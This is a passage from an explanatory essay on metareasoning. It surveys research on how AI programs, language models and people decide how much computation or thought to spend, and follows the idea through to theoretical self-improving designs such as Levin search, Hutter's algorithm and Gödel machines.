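To use the formula, engineers also have to measure how much planning helps. Breese and Horvitz did so for belief networks, the type of model used to estimate the probability of respiratory failure in the intensive-care example. A program can solve a network faster if it first groups the propositions into suitable clusters, but looking for good clusters takes time. In *Ideal Reformulation of Belief Networks* (1990), their program weighs whether to keep searching for clusters or solve the best version it has found so far. They found that the benefit of weighing this choice depended heavily on how quickly a solution lost value with delay.

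A profile measured on one set of problems can also be misleading on another. Svegliato and Zilberstein object in *Adaptive Metareasoning for Bounded Rational Agents* that existing methods need extensive preparation and rely on assumptions that limit their use in the real world. In *Meta-Level Control of Anytime Algorithms with Online Performance Prediction*, Svegliato, Wray and Zilberstein instead have the system predict an algorithm's progress while the algorithm runs. This adapts better to unfamiliar problems, but some of the metalevel work that was done beforehand now uses time available for the decision.

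### Planning while the world changes

A drone planning in mid-air must hover to avoid falling, which drains its battery. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lin, Kolobov and colleagues, 2015) studies agents in situations like this. At each step, the agent either takes the action its current plan recommends or spends the step improving the plan, and the world may change while it plans. The best choice depends on both the state of the world and how far the planning program has progressed.

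They proved that making this choice optimally is at most polynomially harder than running the planning program to the end. Roughly, if planning takes N steps, the time for optimal metareasoning grows no faster than a fixed power of N, whereas an exponentially harder problem might take 2^N steps.

This result is of limited practical help to an agent, because the proof works by running the planning program until it finishes and recording every state it passes through. An agent that did the same would have a finished plan before it had decided whether planning was worthwhile. Optimal metareasoning also takes noticeably longer than planning, so the agent would have to ration its metareasoning as well. Lin and colleagues conclude that this leads to an infinite regress and use an approximation instead.

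One planning program keeps, for each action, an upper limit on the expected cost of reaching the goal through that action. These limits fall as planning continues, and the agent prefers the action with the lowest limit. The metalevel assumes that the next round of planning will lower each limit by no more than the last round did. The more successful of its two versions also assumes that every limit will fall by the same fraction of its last drop. Like Russell and Wefald's programs, the metalevel values a round of planning as if no more would follow.

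Suppose action A has a limit of 18, which fell by 1 in the last round, and action B has a limit of 20, which fell by 6. If the next round lowers each limit by 40% of its last drop, both will be 17.6. If the percentage is higher, B's limit will be lower than A's. When every percentage from 0 to 100 is equally likely, another round reduces the expected cost by 0.9, so the agent should continue planning if a round costs less than that. The estimate is quick to make and requires no training data.

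Lin and colleagues tested the method in four simulated worlds, each a 100-by-100 grid with winds that push the agent around. Planning could help a great deal in the simplest world. In one set of trials, the agent's crude starting plan had an expected cost of 1,089, while the best possible plan had a cost of 104. The method beat every fixed schedule they tried, such as planning for a set number of rounds and then acting, even when they picked the best schedule for each setting with hindsight. In a second world, where planning and moving both cost about ten times as much in the starting cell as elsewhere, the agent left that cell quickly and did most of its planning later.

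The method did badly in a third world, where most winds carried the agent away from its goal while it planned. The agent sometimes drifted into a cell it had never visited. It had no record there of how fast the limits were falling, so it had to plan for another round, during which it could drift into another unfamiliar cell. It would have been close to optimal to plan for one to three rounds at the start and then act without planning further. The method did much better in a fourth world, which was the same except for an extra wind that could bring the agent back.

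Lin and colleagues tried to avoid the single-step assumption by looking several rounds of planning ahead, but performance was poor because prediction errors accumulated. A more sophisticated metalevel may therefore not be better, even ignoring the time it takes, if it relies on poor forecasts of the agent's own progress.

### Learning a metalevel policy

A program can instead learn from practice which computations are worth running. Callaway and colleagues developed a method for this called Bayesian metalevel policy search. It relies on two quantities that are fairly easy to calculate. One is the gain from running a single computation and then acting, which is usually too low an estimate of what the computation is worth. The other is the gain from learning everything at once, which is usually too high. The true value lies somewhere between them, so the method estimates it as a weighted mixture:

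w₁ × (gain from one step) + w₂ × (gain from knowing everything) + w₃ × (gain from knowing everything relevant to this computation) − w₄ × cost

The first three weights add up to one. The fourth is at least one, because a computation may lead to others that also use resources. The program tries different weights on practice problems and keeps those with the highest average score.

The mixture can correct the one-step policy's mistake in the two-number example. There, learning the first number alone gained nothing and cost 0.1, while learning both at no cost would gain 0.5. If the weights are 0.7 for one step, 0.3 for knowing everything and 1 for cost, the first computation has an estimated value of 0.15 − 0.1 = 0.05, so the agent runs it. It then learns the second number only if the first is 6, as the best possible policy does, and each step takes only a few multiplications.

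Callaway and colleagues compared the method with the best possible policy in three kinds of problem. In a yes-or-no prediction task, where the agent had to decide when to stop gathering evidence, the learned policy scored at most about 5% below the optimum. When choosing among two to five actions, it reached 99.1% of the optimal score. A general-purpose deep learning method did slightly worse than even the one-step policy, despite more than five times as much practice. The blinkered policy did very slightly better than the learned one.

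In the third task, the agent had to plan a route through a branching tree and could reveal the reward at any point in exchange for a deduction from its score. The learned policy reached 98.4% of the optimum on the two smallest tree sizes. Computing the optimum for larger trees would have taken more than six hours. Across all sizes, the learned policy averaged 0.39 per move, compared with 0.37 for a version of the blinkered policy and 0.31 for the one-step policy. Revealing everything before moving averaged −1.74.

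These scores leave out the time spent choosing computations. Callaway and colleagues included it when they tested the method on their tornado example, with 24 hours to decide about 10 or 30 cities. The penalty is 1 for evacuating a city and 20 for failing to evacuate a city that the tornado hits hard. Each simulation takes between 15 minutes and 24 hours. The program took one to three milliseconds to choose which city to simulate next. Even when the researchers counted each choice as taking 3.6 seconds, the program had time for at most one fewer simulation, and it made better decisions than a policy that divided the simulations equally among the cities.

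The scenario was hypothetical, and it favoured metareasoning because running a simulation took much longer than choosing which one to run. The method also assumes the agent has an exact model of how its computations work. The time needed to calculate the gain from knowing everything can grow exponentially with the number of unknowns, so the metalevel could become slow again on large problems.

### Language models that ration their reasoning

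A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, most of them words or parts of words. It often answers difficult questions more accurately if it first writes out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought. But every token takes computing time, and many questions don't need the extra steps. De Sabbata, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, adapted the value of computation to train models to reason at length only when it helps. They score a chain of thought z, for a question x with correct answer y, as:

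R = log π(y | z, x) − log π(y | x) − γ log l(z)

π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives the correct answer immediately, and π(y | z, x) is the probability that it does so after the chain of thought. The number of tokens in the chain is l(z), and γ sets how heavily length counts.

If γ is 0.1, a chain of 100 tokens has a cost of about 0.46. If the chain raises the probability of a correct answer from 0.2 to 0.8, the gain is about 1.39 and the reasoning is worthwhile. If it raises the probability from 0.90 to 0.95, the gain is only about 0.05, and the model should have answered at once. Because the cost grows with the logarithm of length, going from 10 tokens to 20 adds as much cost as going from 500 to 1,000. Actual computing costs don't grow this way, but De Sabbata and colleagues found that training was more stable and gave better results with the logarithmic cost than with one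 proportional to length.

In each round of training, the model writes four chains of thought for every question. If none leads to the right answer, the model tries again with the answer as a hint. The researchers keep the highest-scoring successful chain for each question and train the model on the chains they kept. They compared the result with ordinary step-by-step prompting and with STaR, an earlier method that trains a model on its own successful chains regardless of length. The table shows accuracy and the average number of tokens generated across four sets of questions on science, common sense, arithmetic and logic.

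| Model | Prompting | STaR | Metareasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 56.6%, 194 tokens | 63.2%, 157 tokens | 64.7%, 123 tokens |
| Llama-3-8B | 63.7%, 148 tokens | 63.9%, 120 tokens | 64.4%, 96 tokens |
| Mistral-7B | 57.5%, 183 tokens | 60.1%, 157 tokens | 60.5%, 114 tokens |

The models trained with the metareasoning score used 20–27% fewer tokens than those trained with STaR, and 36–37% fewer than with prompting. Their accuracy differed from STaR's only within the margin of error, so the benefit was the reduction in tokens. Without any chain of thought, the models averaged between 51% and 56% accuracy.

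Compared with STaR, metareasoning training shortened Mistral-7B's reasoning mostly on questions that needed little thought, rather than equally on all questions. To test this, the researchers separated questions that Phi-2 could answer without reasoning from those it could not. Mistral-7B used 32 tokens on the easy questions and 125 on the hard ones after metareasoning training, compared with 98 and 149 after STaR.

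Training has changed how likely the model is to continue or stop reasoning at each point, so the model rations its reasoning without a separate step. It doesn't calculate the value of its reasoning when it answers a question, and it couldn't use the formula to do so, because the formula requires the correct answer. These three models are small by the standards of 2026, so the percentages are a poor guide to what the largest models could save. But the results show that a model can learn to adjust its effort to a question without first making a separate estimate of how hard the question is.

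Besides choosing how long to reason, a model has to choose an approach, and it can start on the wrong one. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* cites a 2025 finding that models which commit early to a poor line of reasoning lose nearly 20% of their performance and seldom recover. It proposes that a model should assess the task and choose a strategy before it begins, but does not test the idea. This assessment would itself use tokens, so it would be worthwhile only if it changed the model's approach often enough.

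### Who pays for the design?

One objection is that these methods move the regress to the designer instead of ending it. The mail sorter doesn't deliberate about its list of networks, but the designer had to find the list. She could also ask how long to spend looking for a better one, which is Conlisk's F(P) again. Like Lipman's fixed point, the best program exists whether or not anyone can find it. The computer scientist Sanmay Das agrees that bounded optimality is the right goal for designers, but points out that designing an agent that provably meets it will typically be impossible because the design problem is itself intractable.

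The usual reply is that the designer runs the search once, while the agent benefits every time it makes a decision. A search too long to justify for sorting one letter can therefore be sensible for a machine that sorts millions. Callaway and colleagues left training time out of their tornado calculation for this reason, and they suggest their method mainly for recurring problems, where repeated use can justify the training time.

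Sharing the effort of the search doesn't tell the designer when to stop, but stopping a little early may not matter much. Russell and Subramanian prove a bound on the loss for their simple machines. Suppose a designer learns the procedures from examples. If each procedure falls short of the best one with the same running time by at most ε, and her estimates of quality are off by at most ε_q, the program she assembles from them falls short of the best possible program by at most ε + 2ε_q. If ε is 0.01 and ε_q is 0.005, she loses at most 0.02 per letter, where a correctly sorted letter is worth 1. She can judge whether reducing that loss would be worth another month of work without knowing the best program.

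The reply is weaker when the future is hard to predict. Das notes that a designer must choose the set of problems for which the agent should be optimal, and that the right choice isn't obvious. The mail sorter's list is best for a particular pattern of arrivals. If letters start arriving twice as fast, the slower networks on the list may hardly ever finish, and somebody has to decide whether working out a new list is worth the effort.

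## Do people spend their thinking time rationally?

When letters start arriving faster, the mail sorter's designer has to work out a new list for it, but people have to adjust their own thinking. It is hard to tell from their mistakes whether they do this well. Someone who gets a sum wrong may have decided that checking it wasn't worth the effort, or may just be bad at sums. If people made mistakes only to save effort, the mistakes should disappear once the stakes are high enough. Conlisk reports that stronger incentives and more practice do reduce systematic errors, but usually only partly. He also cites experiments by Mark Pingle (*Costly optimization*, 1992) and by Vernon Smith and James Walker (1993) as confirming that the time and effort that deliberation takes matter.

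A more direct test requires the experimenter to know the value of thinking longer and to observe when each person stopped. Later experiments came closer by using problems with known payoffs and recording what people looked at or chose while deciding.

### Looking for the largest sum

In *Search and Satisficing* (2011), Caplin, Dean and Martin asked students to choose among 10, 20 or 40 amounts of money. Each amount was written in words as a calculation with three or seven operations, such as "seven minus three plus nine minus four". The students knew that the amounts averaged about $4 and could not exceed $35. They had no time limit, so thinking took only time and effort.

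In this version, 22 students made 657 choices. They missed the best option 38% of the time and lost an average of $3.12 per round, or 17% of the best amount. With 40 options of seven operations each, they missed the best one 65% of the time and lost $7.12.

To see how the students searched, Caplin and colleagues ran a second version with 76 students. They paid each student for whichever option the student had selected at a random moment within two minutes, which gave students a reason to always select the best option they had found so far. In 90% of rounds, students never switched to a lower amount. This suggests that they worked out the sums correctly, one at a time, and stopped before seeing them all. If they had looked at every option and miscalculated, they would have switched to lower amounts more often.

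Most students stopped once they found an amount above a fixed level, as Simon's satisficers do. With one level for each type of round, this rule matched about 86% of their decisions to stop or continue when the sums were simple and 78% when the sums were complex. Stopping at random would have matched 50%.

An optimal searcher also stops at a fixed level in the first version, called the reservation value. It is the amount r at which examining one more option costs as much as it is expected to add:

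∫ (x − r) p(x) dx = cost of examining one option, taken from x = r upwards

Here p(x) is the probability density of the amounts. The reservation value should be lower when the sums take more effort, and the students' levels were generally lower for complex sums. But the reservation value should not depend on the number of options, because examining one more takes the same effort and has the same expected gain in a long list as in a short one. In the first version, the students' level for simple sums rose from $10.05 with 10 options to $11.73 with 20 and $16.38 with 40. For a student who cares only about average earnings, these levels imply that the effort of examining a sum is equivalent to losing about 32 cents in the shortest list and about 6 cents in the longest, although the sums were equally hard.

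Caplin and colleagues suggest that people may search longer in large sets in daily life, where searching also teaches them what is available, and bring that habit into the laboratory. The second version supports the idea that people follow a rule of thumb. An optimal searcher would lower the level during each round, because the moment that determines payment is increasingly likely to have passed. The students' choices showed no sign of this. They did seem to search less overall, missing the best option 43.6% of the time, compared with 39.5% for students with the same time limit who were paid for their final choice.

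Other experiments found that people use partly optimal rules. Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011) tracked participants' eyes as they chose under time pressure, and found that people stopped searching by a rule that combined features of optimal search and satisficing. Gabaix, Laibson and colleagues (2006), in *Costly Information Acquisition*, tested a model in which people act as if their next round of search were their last. This is close to Russell and Wefald's single-step assumption. The model matched people's behaviour better than the fully rational model wherever the two models' predictions clearly differed.

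### Learning which way to think

People also have to choose a way of thinking. In *Strategy Selection as Rational Metareasoning* (2017), Lieder and Griffiths propose that people learn to predict how well each strategy will do on a problem from features they can see at a glance, such as the number of options. They then tend to pick the strategy with the highest value of:

expected reward − γ × expected time

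The number γ is the value of a unit of time, which people can learn from how fast they have been earning. Suppose a careful method earns 60 cents on average and takes 20 seconds, while a quick guess earns 40 cents and takes 2 seconds. If a second is worth 2 cents, the careful method nets 20 cents after subtracting the value of the time spent, and the guess nets 36, so guessing is better. At half a cent per second, the careful method is better because it nets 50 cents and the guess nets 39.

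In the first of four online experiments, 100 people learned two methods of sorting numbers. One was faster for short or nearly sorted lists, and the other, merge sort, was faster for long lists in nearly reverse order. The participants then chose a method for each new list in a series, knowing they would have to carry out one of their choices. They picked merge sort for 82% of the lists where it was faster, but for less than a third of the others. Merge sort had been slower on most of the practice lists, so people who simply chose the method that had worked best on average would have done badly.

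In the second experiment, thinking was a waste of time. Another 100 people had four minutes per block to win points from gambles, and had to click to see each possible payoff. In a quarter of the problems, every payoff was close to 1,000 points, so the best strategy was to pick a gamble at random in those problems and skip the rest. People looked at one or more payoffs in 37% of problems in the first block and 19% in the last. They also earned points faster by the last block, and their average reward per decision did not change significantly.

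They might also have been getting bored, so Lieder and Griffiths designed a third experiment in which people should learn to think more. It began with both high-stakes and low-stakes gambles. The high-stakes gambles then disappeared, which left the low-stakes ones as the only way to win points. Among the 144 people in the analysis, the average number of payoffs checked per low-stakes problem rose from 4.97 to 6.42. Their overall rate of loss also fell, but this is weaker evidence, because they could not skip the losing gambles and could reduce their losses just by slowing down. They also checked fewer payoffs in the losing gambles, and neither boredom nor general slowness would explain both this decrease and the increase in the low-stakes gambles.

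In the fourth experiment, 100 people decided which of two companies should get a loan. In half the cases the most reliable rating gave the right answer, and in the other half they had to weigh all the ratings. Using either method every time would have given the right answer half the time. The participants' choices matched the appropriate method in 70% of the first ten cases and 80% of the last ten. But they did well even on the first case, so some may have been using a single method that works for both kinds of case.

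### Planning one click at a time

Planning is usually hidden, but *A resource-rational analysis of human planning* introduced a way to trace it. A later series of four experiments compared each step of people's planning with an optimal policy. In the first, 95 people guided a cartoon spider through a web, three moves at a time. Each of 16 locations was worth −10, −5, 5 or 10 points. People could look ahead by clicking on a location to see its value before they moved, but each click made them wait three seconds.

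The researchers derived the optimal policy from a metalevel Markov decision process like the one Hay and colleagues use. On average, people earned 0.92 fewer points per round than the optimal policy would have earned with the same number of clicks, and 4.94 more than random clicking. Like an optimal planner, they were more likely to stop when the best route they had found was well ahead of the next best, but the size of this lead influenced them less.

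In the second experiment, 298 people faced one of three arrangements of rewards. The best strategy was to check all the starting points first when the largest gains and losses could only be at the start of each path, and to follow one path all the way when they could only be at the end. People changed the order in which they searched to suit the arrangement. In the third experiment, 291 people could click anywhere, and when the largest values were at the end of the path, they were most likely to look there first.

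But they also tended to look ahead in the order they would travel. When values were equally large everywhere, 92% of their clicks followed this order, compared with 76% for the optimal policy. This hurt their performance only slightly, since a planner who always looks forward does nearly as well as the optimal policy in that arrangement. The tendency appeared again in the fourth experiment, where 93 people planned road trips and typed in city names to see hotel prices. They departed from the forward order in only 7% of searches, but were more likely to depart from it when that was more valuable.

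The optimal model predicted people's clicks better than combinations of known shortcuts in seven of the eight settings. A one-step model did poorly, unlike in the experiments of Gabaix and colleagues. The single-step assumption may fail for route planning, as it did in the two-number example. The spider task kept every uncovered value on screen, so people didn't have to remember any, and it gave them immediate feedback over many rounds. People may plan worse without these advantages.

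### Can any behaviour be made to look optimal?

The strategy and planning experiments both use resource-rational analysis. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) describes it as a new form of rational analysis, an older method that explains how the mind works in terms of the goals its operations serve. Resource-rational analysis includes the cost of mental resources in the person's utility function. A researcher specifies the problem, the available mental operations and their costs, then works out the best way to use those operations and compares it with what people do. If the two differ, the researcher may revise the assumptions about operations and costs and test again.

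Critics object that a researcher who is free to choose the penalty for thinking can make almost any behaviour look optimal. Suppose a person expects to gain 6 points from a first look at a problem, 3 from a second and 1 from a third. Stopping after one look is optimal if each look carries a penalty of between 3 and 6 points, and stopping after two is optimal if the penalty is between 1 and 3. Every stopping point fits some penalty, so we can't tell from her stopping point alone whether she stopped at the right time.

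We could make the students who chose among sums look optimal in the same way, by assuming that examining a sum took 32 cents' worth of effort in a short list and 6 cents' worth in a long one, but this would only restate their behaviour. The planning experiments are a harder case. The researchers suggest that people plan forward because thinking about the steps out of order takes more effort. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the habit, and in the road-trip experiment a simple shortcut predicted people's choices better than the optimal model until the researchers added this extra effort to the model.

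Defenders reply that researchers can test assumptions about costs with other evidence. If the person above stops after two looks, and three looks in a new problem would gain her 10, 5 and 4 points, she should take all three. Stopping after two again would count against the model, unless the researcher assumed that her costs had changed. Lieder and Griffiths measured the costs of sorting in advance by timing 200 other people. One comparison took about 0.2 seconds with one method and 1.1 seconds with merge sort. The planning researchers estimated a single cost per click for each person from some rounds and tested the model on others.

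Models of this kind can also fit the data less well than simpler ones. On data from an earlier investment experiment, a model in which people learn only which strategy works best on average had less than half the squared error of Lieder and Griffiths's own model. The reply is convincing where researchers measure costs separately or use them to predict new behaviour, but not where they adjust the costs to fit each result.

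### Rules and feelings in place of calculation

Lieder and Griffiths point out that a full cost-benefit analysis of the available strategies would usually take much longer than using the most accurate one, and could lead to an infinite regress. In their model, a person instead combines a few features of the problem using weights learned from experience, which they estimate the brain could do in a fraction of a second. The planning experiments do not show how people come so close to a policy that covers more than four billion possible patterns of revealed values.

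Many psychologists believe that feelings may also help people decide how long to think. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* cites a 2024 model by Callaway and colleagues in which a person who can't recall a name may still feel that she knows it. This feeling helps her keep searching her memory while success is likely and give up when it isn't. A feeling that comes without calculation could end the regress, much like the gut-level preferences of Lipman's agent. But people don't always act on such feelings, as the bat-and-ball question shows.

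*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) suggests that people and AI models use further thinking time differently on H-ARC, a set of visual grid puzzles. The models wrote longer chains of reasoning on the puzzles that took people longer. But on any given puzzle, people spent longer on the attempts that succeeded, while the models wrote more on the attempts that failed. People may have given up when they sensed that they were getting nowhere, which could be a good use of time. But some may have stopped when a little more thought would have found the answer, and the length of an attempt doesn't show what more thought would have achieved. The paper proposes an experiment that would measure this for the models by varying how much computation they can use.

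None of these experiments goes very far into the regress. The students' search for the largest sum shows when people stop searching, and the sorting and gambling experiments show how people choose a way of thinking and get better at choosing. Lieder and Griffiths also define the best way of learning to choose, but they don't test whether people learn that way, or whether anyone deliberates about how to learn.

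## Can a program optimize the search that improves it?

A program can read its own code and replace any part of it, including the part that searches for better code, whereas people can't inspect or rewrite the process by which they learn to think. Computer scientists have worked out in theory how far this could go, using designs for which they can prove that, in some sense, no other method does better. The regress should therefore be easy to see in what the proofs leave out.

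### Trying every program at once

In 1973 the Soviet computer scientist Leonid Levin described a way to solve a large class of problems, those whose answers are easy to check, without knowing a method for any of them. For example, finding two primes whose product is a given 300-digit number may take a very long time, but multiplying a proposed pair takes a moment.

Levin's universal search runs every possible program in parallel and checks each output until one is right. A program of l bits gets a fraction 2⁻ˡ of the computing time, so each extra bit halves its share. The shares add up to no more than one if no program is the beginning of another. In practice, the search works in rounds. Each round has a time limit, and each program runs for its share of that limit. If none finds the answer, the limit doubles for the next round.

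If some program p of length l(p) can solve the problem, the search takes at most:

2^l(p) × (running time of p + time to check its answer)

Suppose a 30-bit program, which is shorter than four letters of ordinary text, would find the answer and check it in one second. The search runs that program for about a billionth of its computing time, so it may take about a billion seconds, or 34 years. The search may take 68 years for a 31-bit program and about 4 × 10²² years for a 100-bit program.

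Levin's search still counts as optimal by the usual standard of the theory of algorithms, which ignores constant factors, as Russell and Subramanian's weaker standard did. The factor of a billion is constant because it depends on the program and not on the size of the problem. If a longer number takes the 30-bit program twice as long to factor, the limit on the search's running time also doubles. But a designer would need a machine a billion times as fast to offset that factor.

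Levin's search avoids the regress because it doesn't compute which program to try next. Each program gets a share of the running time that is fixed in advance, regardless of what the search finds. *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* says that versions covering only a small set of programs can still be very practical, and that people presumably used such methods long before 1973.

### Searching for proofs

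Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, gives matrix multiplication as an example of a problem where, as far as he knew, checking an answer took about as long as computing it. A search that checks a huge number of wrong products would therefore be pointless.

His own algorithm looks for proofs instead of testing answers. It starts from an exact specification of the problem, such as a slow program that solves it. It spends a tenth of its computing time listing every possible proof in a formal system, shortest first. Whenever a proof shows that some program always gives the same answers as the slow one within a stated time limit, the algorithm adds that program to a list. It spends another tenth calculating these limits for the current input. In the remaining 80%, it runs the listed program with the lowest limit, first for one step, then for two,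 four, eight and so on, switching between runs if it has found a better program.

Hutter proves that for an input x the total time is at most:

5 × t_p(x) + d_p × time_t(x) + c_p

Here p is any program that provably solves the problem, t_p(x) is its proven time limit, and time_t(x) is the time it takes to calculate that limit. The constants d_p and c_p depend on p but not on x.

The factor of 5 comes from the doubling. The first run long enough for p to finish is at most twice as long as p needs, and all the earlier runs combined are shorter than that run. Together, the runs therefore take at most four times as long as p would. They use only four fifths of the computing time, so the factor rises to 5. The middle term usually matters little for large inputs, because most time limits are quick to calculate.

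The constant c_p is the time needed to find the proof. It doubles with every extra bit of proof, so for a proof of 1,000 bits, about as long as this sentence, it exceeds 10³⁰⁰ steps. A computer that had run a billion billion steps a second since the Big Bang would have completed fewer than 10³⁶. The algorithm does this work only once, because it can save its list of proofs and continue from there with the next input. Spreading the work over many uses was a good defense of the mail sorter's designer, but no number of uses could make up for 10³⁰⁰ steps.

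Matrix multiplication shows how strange the guarantee is. The textbook method takes about 2n³ steps for tables with n rows, and a method from 1969 takes a multiple of n^2.81. Hutter did not know whether a method taking only about n² log n steps existed, but if one did, and somebody could in principle prove it, his algorithm would match it to within a factor of five on large enough tables. In November 2026 the AI company OpenAI ruled out such a method by proving that the exponent can't go below 9/4, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026). The company had shown in October that 9/4 was attainable. Hutter's algorithm had therefore been able to multiply enormous tables in little more than n^2.25 steps since 2002, but nobody knew this because nobody could run it for long enough.

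Hutter admits that the constants seem to rule out using the algorithm directly, and suggests that a cleverer theorem prover might shrink them. The algorithm can't make that change itself, because its order of proofs and its 10-10-80 split are fixed. It also can never put itself on its own list. A formal proof that it works correctly would also prove that its formal system is free of contradictions, and Kurt Gödel showed that no consistent system of this kind can prove that about itself.

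### A machine with no fixed part

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber objected that such designs can never eliminate their own slowdowns, which he says typically far exceed a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) proposes a program in which every part is open to change.

It begins as two programs that share a computer. The solver deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning program. The proof searcher starts with axioms that describe the hardware, the time each instruction takes, whatever is known about the environment, the machine's own initial code, and the utility it should maximize. It looks for a piece of new code together with a proof that:

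u(switch to the new code at time t) > u(keep the present code at time t)

When the searcher finds such a proof, the machine switches to the new code, which may overwrite anything, including the searcher. The time t lies slightly in the future because checking the proof and switching take time.

Keeping the present code means continuing to search, so the right-hand side includes the value of any better rewrite the searcher would find later. Suppose the machine earns 10 a day and has 100 days left, and it can prove that in ten days its search will find a rewrite that raises its earnings to 15 a day. If it keeps its present code until then, it will earn 10 × 10 + 90 × 15 = 1,450. Today it has a rewrite that would raise its earnings to 12 a day but delete the searcher. Switching would earn only 100 × 12 = 1,200, so the machine should keep its present code. If the same rewrite kept the searcher,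 the machine could earn 12 a day for ten days and 15 a day after that, for a total of 1,470, and it should switch. A machine that compared only 12 with 10 would switch in both cases.

Schmidhuber's optimality theorem generalizes this. If the axioms are consistent, any rewrite the machine makes is worth more than waiting for the searcher to produce another one.

This is also Schmidhuber's answer to the regress. The Gödel machine has one utility function, which covers the time that every part of it uses, so unlike Mongin's firm, it doesn't leave part of the accounting to the next level. It applies the same inequality to changes to the solver, the searcher, and the way it makes changes, and a proof about one rewrite takes account of all the later rewrites that it makes possible. Schmidhuber concludes that all the metalevels are "automatically collapsed into one."

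Such proofs need not be hard, because the machine only has to show which side of the inequality is larger, without calculating either. If a change doubles the speed of some routine in the searcher and takes a moment to install, a machine with years left to run can probably prove that the change is worthwhile. Schmidhuber also imagines an agent with an empty fridge half an hour before the shops close at 8:30 p.m. It has no time to plan the best route, but it can prove that setting out now is better than going hungry, and work out the details later. Small rewrites are often easier to justify than a complete redesign.

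### The search before the first proof

The regress does collapse for any rewrite the machine can prove useful. But until it finds its first proof, the machine runs the searcher its designer gave it, and nobody has shown that this searcher is good.

Schmidhuber's suggested starting point is a version of Levin's search. It tries short programs that write proofs, and gives shorter ones a larger share of the time. Suppose these programs are built from eight possible instructions, and the shortest one that proves anything useful is 20 instructions long. That program gets 1/8²⁰ of the time, or about one part in a billion billion. If it needs 1,000 steps to write its proof, a computer that runs a billion steps a second could take about 36,000 years to get there. The machine might then speed up its searcher and find the next proof much sooner, but it has to find the first one with the original searcher.

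Schmidhuber acknowledges that the initial searcher is optimal only in a sense that ignores constant factors, and that his theorem holds relative to whichever searcher the machine starts with. He ends by asking which theorems a designer should build in as axioms so that the machine does not have to prove them from scratch. The designer faces this question before the machine starts, and has to decide how long to spend on it.

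The initial searcher also doesn't calculate whether a proof is worth looking for. Suppose a rewrite would save the machine one hour over its lifetime, and proving this takes two hours. The machine should still make the change once it has the proof, because the two hours are already gone, but it would have been better off without the search.

The machine also needs a proof before it can stop searching for improvements, because deleting the searcher is a rewrite like any other. Schmidhuber gives the example of an environment in which the best policy is to press the same lever forever, so the machine can delete everything else, including the searcher. In a richer environment, it would have to prove that whatever the searcher might still find is worth less than the time the searcher uses. If nothing is left to find but the machine can't prove it, the searcher keeps using its share of computing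 time for as long as the machine runs. A seller who satisfices, by contrast, can stop looking once she has an acceptable offer, without proving that further search isn't worthwhile.

### Changes the machine can't prove useful

Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic, with axioms that a program can list, leaves some true statements unprovable. Some of these may be statements that a particular rewrite would be useful, and the machine has to ignore those rewrites however much computing power it has. For many other useful rewrites, a proof will exist but be too long to find in time.

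Schmidhuber replies that where no proof exists, humans can't do much either. This seems to overlook that engineers constantly adopt changes they can't prove useful, because the changes worked when tried. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) accordingly replaces the proof with a statistical test. Unlike a proof from true axioms, a test can approve a bad change by luck, but it can also approve good changes that a proof searcher would never prove useful.

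A deeper difficulty arises when the new code also reasons by proof. Before replacing its own reasoning, a machine would ideally establish that everything the new version proves will be true. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that the machine can't establish this even for the reasoning it already uses, because Löb's theorem implies that a consistent system of this kind can't prove that all its own proofs are reliable. A machine that required such a guarantee would therefore reject an exact copy of itself.

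Relaxing the requirement can cause the opposite problem. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) show that a naive agent in one model based on formal logic can put off an important task forever. Each day it proves that tomorrow's version of itself will do the task, so it leaves it undone, and tomorrow's version reasons the same way.

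The Gödel machine only has to prove that switching has higher utility, which is less than a general guarantee. This may avoid the difficulty when the switch is to a faster subroutine. But in the example with 100 days left, the total of 1,470 depended on what the searcher would do after the switch, and the machine can't establish that without relying to some extent on the searcher's later proofs. *Paradoxes of rational agency* suggests that one way out may be to limit which parts of its code the machine is allowed to rewrite. Part of the machine would then be fixed for logical reasons rather than to save computation.

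Bas Steunebrink, a computer scientist who was helping to build a Gödel machine, said the implementation was still under way ten years after Schmidhuber published the design (*Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*, interview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2013).

### Problems with no fastest program

In 1967 the computer scientist Manuel Blum proved that some problems have no fastest program, or even an approximately fastest one. A machine solving such a problem might therefore never finish improving its code, even if it could prove every true statement about that code.

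Blum's speedup theorem says that for any speedup, such as from 2ᵗ steps to t, there is a problem for which every program can be replaced by another that is at least that much faster on all but a finite number of inputs. If a program for this problem takes 2¹⁰⁰ steps on some very large input, a faster program may take only 100. The theorem applies to the faster program too, so a third program might take six.

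The speedups can't continue forever on the same input, because every program takes at least one step. The theorem is consistent with this limit because it allows for exceptions. Each program in the series may be no faster on some finite set of inputs, and these sets grow along the series, so an input large enough to benefit from one improvement is too small to benefit from some later one.

Hutter notes that the programs in such a series also get longer, and that no program can generate the series. His algorithm is consistent with Blum's theorem because it considers only programs with a proof of correctness and a proven time limit. Schmidhuber's machine likewise uses only speedups it can prove. Both designs therefore have a well-defined goal even for Blum's problems, though they never consider some faster programs.

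An agent that refused to act until it had the fastest program would never act on one of these problems. But Blum constructed them for his proof, and they don't resemble anything people need to compute. The theorem also allows programs and inputs of any length, whereas a machine with limited memory, like Russell and Subramanian's eight-megabyte computer, always has a best program. Real agents are more likely to have the opposite problem of already running a program as good as any without knowing it.

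### How would an agent know that nothing is left?

The Fourier transform breaks a signal, such as a sound recording, into the frequencies that make it up. Computing it directly takes about N² operations for N samples. In 1965 James Cooley and John Tukey published the fast Fourier transform, which takes about N log N. For a million samples, that is roughly 20 million operations instead of a trillion. Medical scanners, audio software and mobile phones all use it, so for decades plenty of capable people have had reason to look for a better method.

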